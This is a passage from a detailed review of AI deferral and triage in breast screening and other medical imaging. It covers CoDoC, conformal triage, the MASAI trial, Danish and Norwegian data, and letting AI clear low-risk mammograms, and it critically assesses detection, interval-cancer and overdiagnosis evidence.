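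In the New York study, recalls fell from 159 to 88 per 1,000, with 53% fewer human readings. This result looks the most impressive, but it is based on very few cancers. The training and test halves together contained 61 examinations with a malignant lesion, so the test half had about 30. One more missed cancer would therefore lower sensitivity by more than three points. The study also counted only cancers that a biopsy confirmed within 120 days. A cancer that the radiologist missed would often not be confirmed that soon, so the radiologists' reported sensitivity of 96.7% is probably too high.

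The tuberculosis test used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, half for training and half for testing. The AI or the radiologist decided who needed a laboratory sputum test. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial products, but required one human reading for roughly every three or four people. It produced no significant gain for the other two, which were the most accurate and far better than the radiologists.

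To find out whether a better deferral method could have helped those two products, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC use up to ten separate bands and train on the test cases. Training on the test cases isn't a fair test of performance, but it gives an upper limit on what any rule based only on the AI's score could achieve. That limit was barely above the AI's own performance. A hospital could run the same analysis on its own records before paying for a router.

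CoDoC also did not help every group equally. Among UK women over 70, the AI had a much lower specificity than the first reader. Although CoDoC had no information about age, it deferred more of these women's examinations. It recovered much of the lost specificity but did not beat the reader.

### Replayed opinions

All of these results come from simulations. When CoDoC deferred a case, a program used the opinion that clinicians had recorded years earlier as the outcome, so no clinician had read the case knowing that a router had deferred it. DeepMind's own summary, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), calls the research "purely theoretical" and mentions plans for evaluation with outside partners. No prospective trial of CoDoC appears to have followed.

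A randomised experiment has since tested the assumption behind such replays, that clinicians do as well on deferred cases as they do without AI, though it did not test CoDoC itself. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. On the decisions where the AI was mostly wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Accuracy partly recovered in another group, which saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of those predictions, but this group left significantly more patients who needed treatment untreated than clinicians without AI did. If radiologists react similarly, a replay overstates how many cancers they would find among deferred cases. However, the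 experiment concerned treatment decisions on written cases, and the size of any such effect in screening is unknown.

### Abstaining when the AI is uncertain

Many imaging systems defer cases based on the AI's uncertainty alone, without estimating how well the clinician would do. This approach has a long record outside mammography. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) reports that a 2017 study of diabetic retinopathy, also led by Leibig, showed that referring the cases where the AI is least confident raises accuracy on the rest. It cites Dolezal and colleagues (2022) as the precedent in pathology, for applying confidence cutoffs to digital tissue slides across institutions.

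A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom tested confidence-based deferral on mammograms in a retrospective study of 41,469 screening examinations, described in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The AI gave each examination a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of how uncertain that probability was. When the AI was certain, it alone decided whether to clear the woman or recall her. Two radiologists read the other examinations. The team set the cutoffs on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

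The strategy deferred 62% of examinations to radiologists. The AI distinguished women with cancer from women without it better on the 38% it kept than on the deferred ones, with an area under the curve of 0.96 against 0.87 (0.5 is chance). Its sensitivity on the kept examinations was 85.4%, against 88.9% for double reading. Overall recall hardly changed, at 23.6 per 1,000 women against 23.9, and neither did cancer detection, at 6.6 per 1,000 against 6.7. The strategy would reduce radiologists' readings by over a third, but the AI would make 19% of the recalls with no radiologist involved, and Verboom, quoted by RSNA, says most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

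These cutoffs worked on data from the same screening unit, but there was no guarantee that they would work on future patients. Conformal triage is meant to provide such a guarantee. *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, by Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, applies the method to an AI that looks for bleeding and other serious abnormalities on head CT scans. The method sorts scans into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups, and the hospital chooses how often the high-risk and low-risk labels must be correct.

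To set the high-risk cutoff, a program tries many possible cutoffs on a calibration set of local scans with known diagnoses. For each cutoff, it calculates the share of scans above it that are normal, and the upper end of a confidence interval around that share. If the hospital wants a positive predictive value of at least 90%, the upper end must be no higher than 10%. If 4 of 100 scans above a cutoff are normal, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 9%, so the cutoff passes. If 1 of 20 is normal, the share is only 5%, but the upper end is about 22%, so the cutoff fails. The program picks the lowest passing cutoff for which all higher cutoffs also pass. It sets the low-risk cutoff the same way, using the share of scans below it that are abnormal.

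The method guarantees, with a probability the hospital also chooses, that the predictive values will not fall below their targets. The guarantee holds for any AI, however badly calibrated, because it relies on the AI's past record and not on its stated probabilities. A bad AI leaves more scans in the uncertain group. But the guarantee requires the calibration scans to be exchangeable with future ones, meaning that shuffling the old and new scans together would not change their statistics. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can break this condition.

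The method abstained on 14% of scans when its targets were 90% for positive predictive value and 95% for negative predictive value. Of the scans it flagged, 8 (5%) were normal, compared with 233 (45%) of those flagged by a single cutoff with the same negative predictive value. Those percentages imply that flagged scans fell from about 520 to 160, and the abnormal scans among them from about 285 to 150. The abnormal scans that were no longer flagged must have gone to the uncertain or the low-risk group.

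A rule that meets the guarantee can also still miss a large share of abnormal scans. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans are abnormal and a rule labels 900 low-risk, including 45 of the abnormal ones. Its negative predictive value is the guaranteed 95%, but it has cleared nearly half of the patients who needed attention.

Angelopoulos and colleagues found that the assumption failed in their own data. They calibrated the rule on scans labeled from routine radiology reports, then tested it on 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had carefully reviewed. The negative predictive value fell below its target because the routine labels were more likely to miss abnormalities. Both sets came from the same hospital and differed mainly in label quality. An expert's hand-designed rule also fared poorly, with a positive predictive value of 0.92 on the carefully reviewed scans and 0.70 on the routine ones.

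### Confident errors

Abstention helps only if the AI's errors fall among the cases it marks as uncertain. In the Dutch study nearly all of them did, and the hybrid strategy would have missed only one of the cancers that screening had found in the test half. It was an early, non-invasive cancer that had produced calcifications in a 52-year-old woman. The AI gave her a low probability of cancer and classed that prediction as certain. The first radiologist had also scored the breast as normal, so the case was hard for humans too. The second radiologist caught the cancer, but under the hybrid strategy neither radiologist would have seen the images.

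Confidence-based deferral can miss many more errors when conditions are rare. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) studied models that detect 25 conditions from chest X-rays, intensive-care records or both. They removed the most uncertain predictions step by step, which should have improved accuracy on the rest. Instead, the area under the curve for the main model, which used both sources, fell from 0.739 on all cases to an average of 0.705 across the different rates of abstention. The models tended to be uncertain when right and confident when wrong, especially about conditions with few training examples.

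Suppose, for example, that 50 of 1,000 patients have a rare condition. The model gives 20 of them scores just above 0.5 but confidently scores the other 30 near zero, because it has learned that the condition is almost always absent. Without deferral, it finds 20 of the 50. If it defers the 100 most uncertain patients, including those 20, it misses all 30 who remain. Its accuracy on the 900 patients it keeps is still 96.7%, because 870 of them do not have the condition. Clinicians may find the 20 deferred patients, so the system as a whole can still improve, but deferral does not help the 30 whom the model missed.

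Temperature scaling did not help the main model, as expected, because it leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. Giving the rare conditions more weight during training improved the average under abstention to 0.764. But it also worsened the overall match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, and Lechuga López and colleagues conclude that this weighting does not solve the problem.

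A conformal guarantee can hide the same failure. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied models trained on one group of lung cancer patients to another group of 123, of whom 28 died within two years. Its version of the conformal method gives each patient a set of outcomes the model cannot rule out. If the set contains only survival, the patient goes without review, and everyone else goes to a clinician. The sets are calibrated to include the true outcome for 90% of patients.

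After a correction for the lower death rate in the new group, the model based on clinical data sent only 42.5% of patients to review, and its prediction sets included the true outcome for 91% of patients, which met the 90% target. Yet 39% of the patients who died did not go to review. For a model based on CT features, the figure was 41%, with or without the correction. The 90% guarantee allows this because it applies to all patients together. If 22.8% of patients die and the sets may be wrong for 10% of all patients, every error could fall on a patient who dies, and as many as 44% of those patients could miss review.

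One remedy is to calibrate separately on the patients who died and those who survived, so that each group has its own 90% guarantee. With the clinical model, this cut the share of deaths released without review to 1.7%, but it sent 95.6% of patients to review, partly because there was too little data. At a 90% guarantee, the rule cannot release anyone unless the calibration set contains at least nine deaths, and sets of 31 patients contained about seven on average. In breast screening, which finds about six cancers per 1,000 examinations, collecting nine cancers would take about 1,500 examinations. Calibration sets of 61 patients nearly always had enough deaths, but the rule still sent 85% of patients to review, presumably because the model could not separate the two groups well.

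Li and colleagues describe their work as an audit of a mechanism, not as clinical validation. Because there were only 28 deaths, the 39% figure varied greatly with how they split the patients. But the 44% bound follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any system with the same guarantee and death rate. A hospital testing a deferral system should therefore count the sick patients the system released rather than rely on overall accuracy.

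Unfamiliar images pose a different problem. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) trained models to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, using 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed the disease. Two models learned to defer through a special training loss, and five others deferred when their estimated uncertainty was high. None used clinicians' answers, so the study tested only whether a model can predict its own errors.

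On ordinary test images, both learned methods became more accurate on the images they kept as they deferred more, but accuracy fell once one deferred more than about 15% of the images and the other more than about 40%. One had learned a shortcut and mostly deferred images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Three of the uncertainty methods became steadily more accurate on the images they kept as they deferred more. But the uncertainty methods were generally overconfident, and small changes in the cutoff sometimes made the deferral rate jump, which would make it hard for a clinic to plan its workload.

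Wundram and Baumgartner then blurred the test images or added random noise. Blur did little harm. With noise, the learned method that had picked up the shortcut consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly and kept those it misclassified. Only two of the uncertainty methods still worked as intended. The more practical of them, called SWAG, draws ten slightly different versions of the network from the later stages of training and measures how much their predictions vary. No model classified glaucoma acceptably on photographs from a camera absent from the training data, so the researchers did not test deferral on those images.

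The same doubts apply to vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. A clinic that uses one through a chat interface may have only the model's stated confidence. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of brain MRI, cites evidence that this stated confidence is often too high and only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones.

Other models might catch errors that an AI cannot recognise itself. Cheuy, Na and colleagues describe a system in which an ensemble of other models monitors a commercial-style brain-haemorrhage detector in real time, so that clinicians need not judge alone which of its outputs to trust. The ensemble can catch errors peculiar to one product, but it is less likely to catch a finding that was rare in all the models' training data, because the other models may miss it too. Their agreement would then make the wrong answer look safer.

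## How does triage to single or double reading perform?

MASAI tested a routing rule in a live screening programme, whereas the deferral studies reused opinions that clinicians had recorded years earlier. The radiologists in MASAI knew which rule they were reading under, and their decisions determined which women got further tests.

The trial ran at four screening sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. The screening programme invites women aged 40 to 74 every 18 months to two years, and some at higher risk every year. Only 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening opted out, so the trial population was almost the same as the usual screening population.

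### What happened to each examination

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women.

1. A radiographer takes the images, and the hospital's image archive then assigns the examination at random to the AI group or the control group. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knows which, so the assignment cannot affect how the radiographer takes the images. The radiologists do know.
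2. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its maker, ScreenPoint Medical, calibrated the scale to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, although only 7.2% of those in the trial scored 10. The program never analyses the control group's images.
3. Examinations that score 1 to 9 go to one radiologist, and those that score 10 go to two. A score of 9.8 or more on the underlying continuous scale, which about 1% of examinations reach, adds a flag for extra-high risk. Radiologists have instructions to recall flagged women unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.
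4. The radiologist sees the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10 the program also marks suspicious spots, but the marks stay hidden until the radiologist has read the images once without them. Scores of 1 to 7 come with no marks.
5. When there is a second reading, the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict.
6. A reader can send a difficult examination to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

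In the control group, two readers assessed every examination without AI. Here too, the second reader saw the first one's verdict, as is normal in the region. A second reader who knows that a colleague has cleared the images may look less carefully, so double reading might have compared better with the AI in a programme whose readers work independently.

Sixteen radiologists at one unit in Malmö read examinations from both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone, which excluded one of the sixteen. The program failed to score 368 examinations, which then got ordinary double reading, but the women still counted in the AI group.

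### Cancers found and readings saved

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the full trial's screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
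| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers, which leaves seven more false positives. That is a small increase, because screening methods that find more cancers usually recall more healthy women as well.

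Readings fell by 44.2%. Each of the 53,043 women in the AI group had one reading, and 3,800 women with a score of 10 and the 368 without a score had a second. Adding two readings for each consensus meeting gives a total of 61,257, within nine of the published number. Almost all of the saving therefore comes from not giving women with scores of 1 to 9 a second reading.

Nobody measured the time saved. Lång and colleagues assumed a pace of 50 examinations an hour, at which the full trial's 48,444 fewer readings would save about 970 hours. But radiologists may take longer over an examination when they read alone or have to check the AI's marks, so 44% fewer readings could save less than 44% of the hours.

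The gain in detection grew during the trial. In the safety analysis it was 20% (244 cancers against 203) and not quite statistically significant. Subtracting those counts from the final totals leaves about 94 cancers against 59 among the last 26,000 women, a gain of about 60%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the AI and coming to trust it. They may be right, but these numbers are small enough that chance could also explain the difference between the two periods.

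### Interval cancers

The investigators made the interval-cancer rate the trial's main outcome because detecting more cancers does not prove that a programme misses fewer. Lund University, where the trial's leaders work, reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Gommers and colleagues give the rates as 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio is 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

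The 20% margin is the largest increase in interval cancers the investigators would accept to save work. At the control group's rate, that is one additional interval cancer per 2,800 or so women screened. The confidence interval was within the margin, so AI-supported screening was noninferior.

Many announcements went further. ScreenPoint Medical put a "12% reduction in interval cancer rate" in its headline, and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also credited the AI with the reduction. The AI group did have 12% fewer interval cancers, but the trial doesn't establish whether the AI caused the difference. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would still turn up in about four trials out of ten (*p* = 0.41). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference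 as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. In a group of 53,000 women, that interval runs from 37 fewer cancers to 15 more.

The same goes for ScreenPoint Medical's claim of 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers. The claim is based on 43 cases versus 59 of subtypes other than luminal A, the subtype with the best outlook. A confidence interval for the ratio of these counts would run from about 0.49 to 1.08, and Gommers and colleagues report the counts only descriptively.

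The trial only narrowly showed noninferiority. With two more interval cancers in the AI group, the upper confidence limit would have been 1.21 by the standard formula, and the trial would have been inconclusive. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the limit would have been about 1.33. The trial was therefore too small to show noninferiority unless the AI group happened to do somewhat better, as it did. The results don't suggest that the AI group was worse off. An increase in interval cancers of more than a fifth is unlikely, and a real reduction of 12%, or even 24%, remains quite possible.

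#### What the higher sensitivity means

Sensitivity here is the number of screen-detected cancers divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. It was 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%, in the AI group and 262 / (262 + 93), or 73.8%, in the control group. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.031), and some readers will take it as proof that the AI group missed fewer cancers.

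The evidence is weaker than that because the two denominators differ. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in one and 355 in the other. If all 76 extra detections had been cancers that would otherwise have appeared before the next screen, interval cancers would have fallen from 93 to about 17, but they fell by only 11. Unless chance explains the difference, most of the extra cancers must therefore be ones that would have come to light at the next screen or later, or never.

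Finding a cancer one round earlier raises sensitivity and can be valuable. Overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused trouble, also raises sensitivity, but it harms women by leading to treatment they did not need. If the AI had added 50 overdiagnosed cancers to the control group's results and changed nothing else, sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 77.0%.

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, as the nearly equal numbers of false positives would lead one to expect.

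### Where is a second reading worth its cost?

In the safety analysis, Lång and colleagues broke down the AI group's results by risk score, which they had not planned in advance. The breakdown covers 39,996 women. Screening detected no cancers among the 306 who had no score.

| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Recalls | Cancers detected | Cancers per 1,000 | Recalls that found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
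| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 4.7 | 17% |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 72.3 | 50% |

Examinations with the top score made up 7% of the total and contained 85% of the detected cancers. Most of these cancers were in the 490 examinations with the extra-high-risk flag, which contained 136, more than one for every four women. The other 2,385 examinations with the top score contained 72.

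At scores of 1 to 7, radiologists read about 5,000 examinations for each cancer they found and recalled 253 healthy women, two-fifths of the AI group's false positives. Some of these recalls had causes other than the AI. Women may also be recalled for symptoms they have noticed themselves, such as a lump, and these symptoms account for a quarter of the recalls at scores of 1 to 9.

The table shows the yield of all reading, but triage depends on how many cancers the second reading adds. The study of 99,013 blinded double readings described earlier allows a rough estimate. In that study, the second radiologist added 82 cancers to the first one's 616, or 13%. The estimate assumes that a second reader would add the same share at every score.

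| Risk score | Second readings | Cancers the second reader would add | Second readings per added cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 0.8 | 38,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 4 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 24 | 120 |

On these assumptions, a second reading is over 300 times as likely to find a cancer at a score of 10 as at a score of 1 to 7. The same study's second readers recalled about five healthy women per 1,000 examinations. At that rate, second readings at scores of 1 to 7 would have led to the recall of about 160 healthy women and perhaps one woman with cancer. The case for skipping second readings is less clear at scores of 8 and 9. A programme with enough radiologists could reasonably read those examinations twice and still avoid three-quarters of its second readings.

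One weakness of the estimate is that it starts from the cancers that readers detected. A cancer missed by both the AI and the single reader does not appear in the table, so a second reader might find more cancers at low scores than the table suggests. Interval cancers broken down by risk score would show how many more, but the abstract of the 2026 paper by Gommers and colleagues divides them by invasiveness, size and subtype, not by score.

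Studies of old mammograms allow a rough estimate of how many of MASAI's 82 interval cancers came from examinations that a single radiologist had read. The version of Transpara used in MASAI has also scored Norwegian mammograms from the screen before a diagnosis. AuntMinnie's *AI gives high risk scores to nearly 40% of breast cancers at screening* reports that 39.4% of the interval cancers had scored 10. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies that found 45%. If MASAI's interval cancers followed the same pattern, 45 to 50 of them would have scored below 10 and been read by a single radiologist. Screening found about as many cancers in that stream, so its sensitivity there would be only around 50%.

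A second reader could not have prevented most of those interval cancers. Lång and colleagues cite reviews in which 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram, which would be 9 to 15 of the 45 to 50. Catching all of these would have taken nearly 49,000 more readings, or at least 3,000 per cancer. That is fewer than the 38,000 per cancer estimated for scores of 1 to 7, but far more than at a score of 10.

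### The extra cancers and the missing ones

Whether the additional 76 cancers are good news depends on what kind they were. Hernström and colleagues give the types.

| Type of cancer | AI group | Control group | Ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive | 270 | 217 | 1.24 (1.04–1.48) |
| Invasive, grade I | 100 | 67 | 1.49 (1.09–2.03) |
| Invasive, grade II | 128 | 118 | 1.08 (0.84–1.39) |
| Invasive, grade III | 35 | 29 | 1.20 (0.74–1.97) |
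| Invasive lobular | 31 | 40 | 0.77 (0.48–1.23) |
| In situ | 68 | 45 | 1.51 (1.03–2.19) |

An in situ cancer has not spread beyond the duct or lobule where it began. Only some in situ cancers would become invasive, so they are the main worry about overdiagnosis. The risk of overdiagnosis is greatest for low-grade ones, and each group had three of them. The AI group had 12 more high-grade ductal in situ cancers, which often become invasive, and nine more intermediate-grade ones, for which the benefit of detection is less certain.

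Sensitivity is a poor guide to how well screening finds in situ cancers. These cancers rarely cause symptoms, so most of those that readers miss are not diagnosed between screens and are left out of the calculation. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reports a sensitivity for in situ cancer of 90.7% in the AI group and 91.8% in the control group, even though screening found 51% more of these cancers in the AI group.

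The increase in grade I invasive cancers has attracted less attention and seems to me at least as important for overdiagnosis.

Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the grade that looks most like normal tissue under the microscope and tends to grow slowly. But the AI group also had more triple-negative cancers (16 versus 6), a fast-growing subtype, and 58 more invasive cancers of 20 mm or less. Larger tumours were about equally common in the two groups. The extra cancers therefore include some that doctors would want to find early and some that they might have done better to leave alone.

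The next screening round should help to distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis. If the AI only brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find in that round, and the two groups' total cancer counts should even out. If the AI group's total stays higher, that would suggest overdiagnosis. Lång told Allegretto that her team plans to study the next round.

Invasive lobular cancer was the only common type that was less frequent in the AI group. Its cells often spread in thin lines without forming a distinct lump, which makes it hard to see on a mammogram, and Hernström and colleagues note that it has a higher risk of becoming an interval cancer. Triage could do harm here if the AI gives a subtle lobular cancer a low score, because one radiologist would then read the mammogram instead of two, and that radiologist would have been told that the risk is low.

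The evidence for this is thin. The confidence interval runs from about half as many lobular cancers with AI to a quarter more. When researchers compare a dozen or more subtypes, one or two will usually look worse with AI by chance. Hernström and colleagues mention a Spanish study that also found fewer lobular cancers with AI, again with small numbers, and a retrospective study that did not find lower AI scores for this type. A count of lobular interval cancers in each group would be more informative than either study.

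### Two changes at once

Women in MASAI's AI group got both triage and AI assistance, and no group got only one of them, so the trial can't separate the effect of triage from that of AI assistance.

Removing 48,000 second readings cannot find more cancers, so the gain in detection presumably came from the assistance, meaning the scores, the marks, or the instruction to recall women with the extra-high-risk flag. Detection also rose in studies of assistance without triage. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which each examination had a single reader and AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. In the Spanish study, which kept double reading and added AI, detection on mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000, though the comparison was with women screened in the past.

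It is harder to work out how many cancers, if any, were missed because of triage. The published totals would be the same if single reading had missed 10 cancers that double reading would have found and assistance had added 86, or if single reading had missed none and assistance had added 76. In the first case, a programme would do better to keep the assistance and restore some of the second readings.

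The clearest test would compare four groups: double reading with and without AI assistance, and triage with the AI's output shown or hidden. Each group would need about 50,000 women to measure interval cancers even as imprecisely as MASAI did. Lång told Allegretto that her team is doing a less expensive analysis, running the AI on the control group's stored images to compare the two trial groups at each score. At a score of 10, both groups had two readers, so any difference must come from the AI assistance and the recall instruction. At scores of 1 to 7, the AI group had no marks, so a difference would reflect both the loss of a reader and the knowledge that the score was low, and the analysis could not separate these two effects.

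The trial also tested the package at only one reading centre, with one AI product and mammography machines from one manufacturer, and most of the radiologists were experienced. The control group's recall rate was 1.9%, about half of Norway's 3.8%, and a programme that recalls more women may already be catching some of the extra cancers that the AI helped find in Malmö.

### Denmark before and after

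Denmark's Capital Region made a similar change to its whole programme in November 2021, with a slightly later version of Transpara. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues) compares women aged 50 to 69 screened in the 13 months before the change with those screened in the 11 months after. Under the new system, one senior radiologist read each examination that scored 5 or less, and two read the rest with AI support. In May 2022 the region raised the limit for single reading to 7. Over those 11 months, 67% of examinations had a single reader, compared with about 92% in MASAI.

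| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Recall rate | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Cancers detected | 423 (0.70%) | 480 (0.82%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 1,452 (2.39%) | 950 (1.63%) |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 22.6% | 33.6% |
| Invasive share of detected cancers | 84.9% | 79.6% |
| Median time since the previous screen | 845 days | 993 days |

Readings fell by 33.5%. On paper this looks even better than MASAI, because false positives fell by a third while detection rose.

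Women in the AI period had gone almost five months longer without a screen (last row of the table), which gave cancers more time to develop. If the number of detectable cancers grew in proportion to the time since the last screen, detection would have risen from 0.70% to 0.82% without AI, the same as the observed rise. Strict proportionality overstates the effect, since some of those cancers would have caused symptoms and been diagnosed in the extra months, but the longer gap could still account for much of the increase.

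A longer gap explains the other changes less easily. It gives no reason for fewer false positives, and it should make tumours larger, yet the share of invasive cancers no bigger than 1 cm rose from 36.6% to 44.9%. The AI is a plausible cause of both changes, but so are other differences between the two periods, such as which radiologists did the reading. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule these out. MASAI avoided this problem through random assignment.

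The Danish figures reinforce a concern from MASAI about the rise in in situ cancers. Of the 57 additional cancers, 34 were in situ and 23 invasive. Per woman screened, in situ cancers rose by about 60% and invasive ones by 11%. Two programmes using nearly the same AI have therefore both found at least 50% more in situ cancers. Lauritzen and colleagues had a minimum follow-up of only 180 days, which is too short to compare interval cancers.

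The remaining reader can catch cancers in examinations that the AI scores low. RSNA's *AI Detects More Breast Cancers with Fewer False Positives* (2024) describes a 62-year-old woman in the Danish study whose examination scored 2, with nothing marked as suspicious. The radiologist who read it alone compared it with her previous mammogram, which the AI could not do, and saw that the tissue had changed considerably. The woman had a 25 mm invasive cancer.

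## What happens when no human reads the low-risk examinations?

A single radiologist read the 62-year-old Danish woman's images and found her cancer. Some researchers propose letting the AI clear the lowest-scoring examinations without any human reader. Under this proposal, the woman would have received a normal result because her AI score was 2. The next chance to find the cancer would have come when it caused symptoms or at her next screen, usually about two years later.

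### What old examinations suggested

Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, collected 2,652 mammography examinations that 101 radiologists had read in nine earlier experiments. Cancer was present in 653 of them. The researchers scored the examinations with an early version of Transpara. They then replaced the radiologists' verdicts on all examinations at or below a chosen cutoff with the lowest level of suspicion, as if the AI had cleared them. A cutoff of 5 removed 47% of all examinations from human reading, including 7% of those with cancer. A cutoff of 2 removed 17% of all examinations, including 1% of those with cancer.

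Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues concluded that clearing did not harm the radiologists' overall performance at any cutoff below 9. They measured performance by the area under the curve, so fewer false alarms could offset missed cancers, and the cutoff of 5 also removed 27% of the examinations with benign lesions. The 7% probably overstates the share of cancers that would be missed, though. About half the examinations came from clinical practice, and some of the cancers were found through a lump or an ultrasound scan and may have been barely visible on the mammogram.

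In 2020, Dembrower, Wåhlin and colleagues ran a similar simulation on Swedish screening data from 547 women with breast cancer and 6,817 healthy women, weighted to resemble a normal screening population. An AI that cleared the lowest-scoring 60% of women would have missed none of the cancers that screening had found. At 70% it would have missed 0.3% of them, and at 80%, 2.6%. The estimate for 70% seems to be based on a single missed cancer, and its confidence interval reaches 4.3%.

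In the same simulation, some high-scoring women had a more sensitive examination after radiologists had cleared them. The top 1% of scores included 24 of the 200 women who later had interval cancers and 48 of the 347 whose cancers appeared at the next screen. A programme could therefore leave low-risk examinations unread, miss a very small number of cancers, and use the freed resources to look for a larger number elsewhere. The 72 cancers are an upper limit, because the extra examination would not find all of them.

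In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023) ran Transpara on 949 screen-detected cancers, 305 interval cancers and 12,642 negative examinations from one Norwegian hospital. They published enough detail to show the trade-off at each score, and the table adds up their counts.

| Scores cleared | Negative examinations cleared | Screen-detected cancers cleared | Interval cancers cleared |
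|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.9% | 3 (0.3%) | 23 (7.5%) |
| 1–3 | 41.5% | 6 (0.6%) | 47 (15.4%) |
| 1–5 | 58.4% | 15 (1.6%) | 74 (24.3%) |
| 1–7 | 73.3% | 26 (2.7%) | 109 (35.7%) |
| 1–9 | 90.9% | 69 (7.3%) | 183 (60.0%) |

Clearing scores 1 to 5 would have removed 54% of all examinations in the sample. In a real programme it would remove slightly more, about 58%, because cancer is much rarer there. Clearing these examinations would also avoid some needless recalls, since 39% of the false positives had scores in this range.

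Clearing the low-risk examinations without a human reading would miss the 1.6% of screen-detected cancers that radiologists found in this group. It would not change the outcome for the 74 women in the group who had interval cancers, 24.3% of all interval cancers. Two radiologists had already read these women's images and missed or dismissed any signs of cancer. Only four of the 74 had a suspicious score from either radiologist, and none of the four got a cancer diagnosis from that screen. The AI would have missed these women's cancers too.

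At Norway's average rates, a programme that screened 100,000 women and cleared examinations with scores of 1 to 5 would miss about nine of the 590 cancers that screening would otherwise detect. About 44 other women would have an interval cancer after an examination that no human had read. Two radiologists would almost certainly have cleared those 44 women as well, but that may be hard to explain to them.

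### What readers find among examinations marked normal

Chance can strongly affect the results of simulations on a few hundred cancers. The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, known as PRAIM, provides a much larger count from a live programme. An AI product called Vara marked 262,055 of 461,818 examinations as normal, and radiologists read them anyway. They recalled 3,067 of these women and found 45 cancers, 1.6% of all the cancers detected. That matches the Norwegian share, although the AI was a different product.

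In PRAIM, radiologists who used the AI's viewing software spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination marked normal and 67 seconds on the others. If each examination had two readings at those speeds, the return on the radiologists' time was as follows.

| | Marked normal | Not marked normal |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 262,055 | 199,763 |
| Cancers detected | 45 | 2,836 |
| Healthy women recalled per cancer detected | 67 | 5 |
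| Reading hours per cancer detected | 126 | 2.6 |

Radiologists found about a fiftieth as many cancers per hour reading the examinations marked normal as they did reading the rest. The investigators calculated that if nobody had read the examinations marked normal, cancer detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. Recalls would have been 15.0% lower than in the control group, compared with 2.5% lower when radiologists read everything.

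The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%, but reading time would have fallen by less, because the examinations marked normal were quicker to read. In the AI group, 59% of examinations were marked normal, and leaving them unread would have saved about 46% of the reading time.

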